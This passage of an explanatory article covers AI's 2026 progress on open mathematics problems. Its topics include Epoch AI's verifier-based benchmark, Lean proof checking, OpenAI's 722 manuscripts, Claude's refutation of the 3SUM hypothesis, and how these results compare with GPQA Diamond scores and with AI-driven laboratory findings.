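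The ratings aren't final. In March 2026, Epoch AI removed a problem that had an AI-generated solution because it had decided that no solution would be worth publishing on its own. The editors also don't fully agree on how important the problems are. One of them, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, told Epoch AI that the best they could hope for was a list of reasonably difficult problems that interest at least some mathematicians.

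### What such a test costs

Open problems are scarce, and Epoch AI retires each one after a solution is published, because later models can look up the answer. Epoch AI also has to pay mathematicians to write the problems and verifiers. It covers part of the cost by selling access to the verifiers, and by September 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer.

The need for a verifier also limits what the test can cover. The problems are mostly in combinatorics and number theory, and each solution is a concrete object or algorithm, so the test leaves out work such as building a new theory. AI systems may be unusually good at problems that a program can check.

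The test has no simple accuracy figure because solved problems are removed, so different models face different sets, and some problems may have no solution. Epoch AI roughly guesses that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems, or 5 to 20, are unsolvable, so a model that solved 30 might have solved every solvable one. Epoch AI doesn't report percentages and prefers to say which levels of difficulty AI has reached.

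It can also be hard to say who solved a problem. In August 2026, a team found a long-sought polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23. One team member said no one could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first credited the solution to humans. The next day it provisionally credited AI with the 668-row Hadamard matrix, which three people and Claude had found. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was essential but didn't work alone.

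### Checking proofs with software

Most mathematical results are proofs, which ordinary verifiers can't check. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave AI systems ten research-level problems that the organizers had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that answers to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

Lean can take over much of that work by checking every step of a proof written as code. Nobody has to know the proof beforehand, or even whether the theorem is true.

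The code still has to state the right theorem, though. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's last theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean accidentally allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this false version, but a similar error can turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

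The statement of an advanced result may depend on thousands of lines of definitions, and compiling the proof can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem was 13 million lines long. A blogger who tried to compile it ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

Epoch AI chose not to use Lean for its open problems, partly because many areas of mathematics are still hard to express in it. Epoch AI also wanted to test whether a model can solve a problem, separately from whether it can write the solution as code.

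Formal proofs can still settle questions from the benchmark. One of the 50 problems amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard one. In six papers dated December 4, 2026, OpenAI argues that the conjecture is false. According to a public build report described in GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough for a disproof. To pass Epoch AI's verifier, a solver would still have to submit the counterexample in the required form.

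### From ten results to 372

In July 2026, Epoch AI argued that impressive AI results in mathematics proved that AI could make important contributions, but didn't show how often it succeeded on problems of interest.

The next release had the same gap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions or new results that an internal version of its Astra model produced on ten problems. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens (the chunks of text that a model writes) at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took this to mean the cost per problem and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

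OpenAI began training a newer model on August 28. By September 21 the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

This time the number of attempted problems is known. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. That percentage depends heavily on how OpenAI chose the problems and what it counts as progress, so it isn't comparable with a score on another set. Still, 9% is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved.

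Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the total, but this figure reflects only the errors people had found so far, so the actual error rate could be higher.

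About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. By Xena's count, 290 theorems have code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so it doesn't confirm the main result.

### How Claude refuted the 3SUM hypothesis

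3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and sweeps through the rest from both ends, looking for two that bring the total to zero. For n numbers this takes about n² steps. Decades of research had produced only slightly faster methods, and many computer scientists assumed that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2. They used this assumption, called the 3SUM hypothesis, as evidence that many other problems were hard too.

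Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the 3SUM hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. They also lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For a billion numbers, the 3SUM saving is less than 2% in theory, and the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead would cancel it in practice. It still refutes the hypothesis, which was that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount.

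Earlier researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM into a problem about multiplying matrices. One matrix has N rows and D columns and the other has D rows and N columns, so their product has N² entries. The solver needs only N²/√D of these entries, and there are three ways to get them:

| Method | Steps, ignoring fixed costs | With D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate each needed entry separately | N²√D | 10 N² |
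| Calculate the whole product | about N² | about N² |
| The new algorithm | N²/D^0.063 | about 0.75 N² |

The new algorithm takes fewer steps than writing down the whole product would. The saving in the table applies only when N is at least D¹⁸. For D = 100, that means a matrix with 10³⁶ rows, far too large for any real computer.

The method adapts one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which repeatedly splits a large multiplication into smaller ones, forming a tree that ends in single multiplications. The new idea is to skip every branch that contributes only to unneeded entries. This works because the needed entries share many of the remaining multiplications, a property of the algebraic identity behind Coppersmith's method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

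Claude found the algorithm while an Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to study open problems in cryptography. Claude's task was to check and improve some codes whose security depends on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. It wrote 16 million tokens without human input. The paper doesn't report how many similar sessions found nothing.

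Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two computer scientists in September 2026. They simplified and strengthened it, and replaced one of Claude's steps with known results that tied it more closely to earlier work. They also developed a version that answers queries about single entries, and used it to refute some cases of three more conjectures. The public version of Claude helped them with writing and checking details, but they took full responsibility for the paper. An internal Anthropic model then verified the main results in Lean.

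A person chose the research area and the starting problem, Claude made the central discovery, and two experts extended it and explained it to their field. Other researchers could soon build on it, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

The discovery also fits a pattern Epoch AI had described in July, in which even the most impressive AI results in mathematics applied known techniques and didn't develop new theory. Much human mathematics works this way too, and in this case two leading experts had tried the general approach without success.

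### GPQA scores over the same months

The table sets leading GPQA Diamond scores beside the progress on open problems.

| Date | Leading score on Diamond | Work on open problems |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 92% (GPT-5.2) | – |
| February 2026 | 95.45% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | By this month, Epoch AI had tried two leading models on its pilot problems, with little promise |
| August 2026 | – | An internal version of Astra produces ten results |
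| September 2026 | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI's newer model passes 100 solved problems |
| October 2026 | 96.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | OpenAI releases results on 372 problems, and Claude's 3SUM algorithm appears |

Between February and October, the top score on Diamond rose by about one point, or two questions. Over the same months, AI went from failing on a handful of open problems to making progress on hundreds. Diamond could not have shown a change that large, because the top scorer in February had missed only nine questions, and some of those may have wrong answer keys.

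The rise since December looks larger when measured by mistakes, which fell from about 16 to about 7, so the models did get better at answering the questions. But nobody could have predicted from about nine more correct answers that models would soon solve famous problems in mathematics.

Diamond also has no mathematics section, so it was never the obvious test for these discoveries. But mathematics exams with fixed answers have the same limit near the top, and Epoch AI's experience with GPT-5.2 Pro shows that a high score guaranteed little. That model and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions of the pilot problems. On the open ones, they sometimes tried search methods when the problem probably needed a new idea, and sometimes gave up after recognizing that the problem was open. Giving up is not a lack of knowledge, and models have little reason to give up on a test whose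 questions all have answers.

High scores came before most of the discoveries, as we would expect if a general-purpose model needs broad knowledge and good reasoning to do research. But timing alone can't establish that it does, because almost every AI score rose in those years. Developers also changed how long models work on a problem, so some of the new results may have come from longer attempts.

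The discoveries often can't be compared directly with GPQA scores because the models behind them were unreleased. OpenAI's October announcement gives no GPQA score for its internal model, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams identify theirs only as an internal version of Claude. Astra is a partial exception because, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports, OpenAI released it in September. If the August version would have scored about the same on GPQA Diamond as the released one, its discoveries came with almost no visible change in GPQA score.

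### Findings that need a laboratory

Axios suggests that AI's skill in mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. That seems likely where a hard calculation is holding up the work. Such skill helps less where researchers are waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond to a drug.

Failed attempts are also less expensive in mathematics than in laboratory science. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, and the main expense was computing time. If each laboratory test of an AI proposal cost $5,000, testing 4,000 proposals would cost $20 million, and a promising result, unlike a computer-checked proof, might still fail to replicate in another laboratory.

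AI systems have nonetheless proposed hypotheses that laboratory experiments supported. In 2025 FutureHouse, the group that audited Humanity's Last Exam, applied a system called Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. Robin searched the literature and proposed treating the disease by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It suggested drugs that might do this, and people tested them on cultured cells. Robin analyzed the results, proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and suggested more drugs. One of these, the existing glaucoma drug ripasudil, increased the cells' uptake of debris.

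Robin therefore did much of the reasoning between experiments, including revising its proposals when results came in. People chose the disease and did all the physical work. The result comes from cells in a dish, so it doesn't show that ripasudil helps patients.

In another 2025 case, the laboratory result came before the AI proposal. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. They had found that the DNA gets into new species by using tails from different viruses, but they hadn't published this. When they asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on Gemini, how the DNA spreads between species, it ranked the same explanation first within two days.

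This was a good test of forming a hypothesis, because the system couldn't look up the answer. It did have a strong hint, because the Imperial team had reported in 2023 that the DNA uses virus tails to spread. The system still had to infer that tails from different viruses would explain why the DNA is found in such a wide range of species. The team's experiments had shown that this explanation was right, and without them the co-scientist's answer would have been only a plausible guess.
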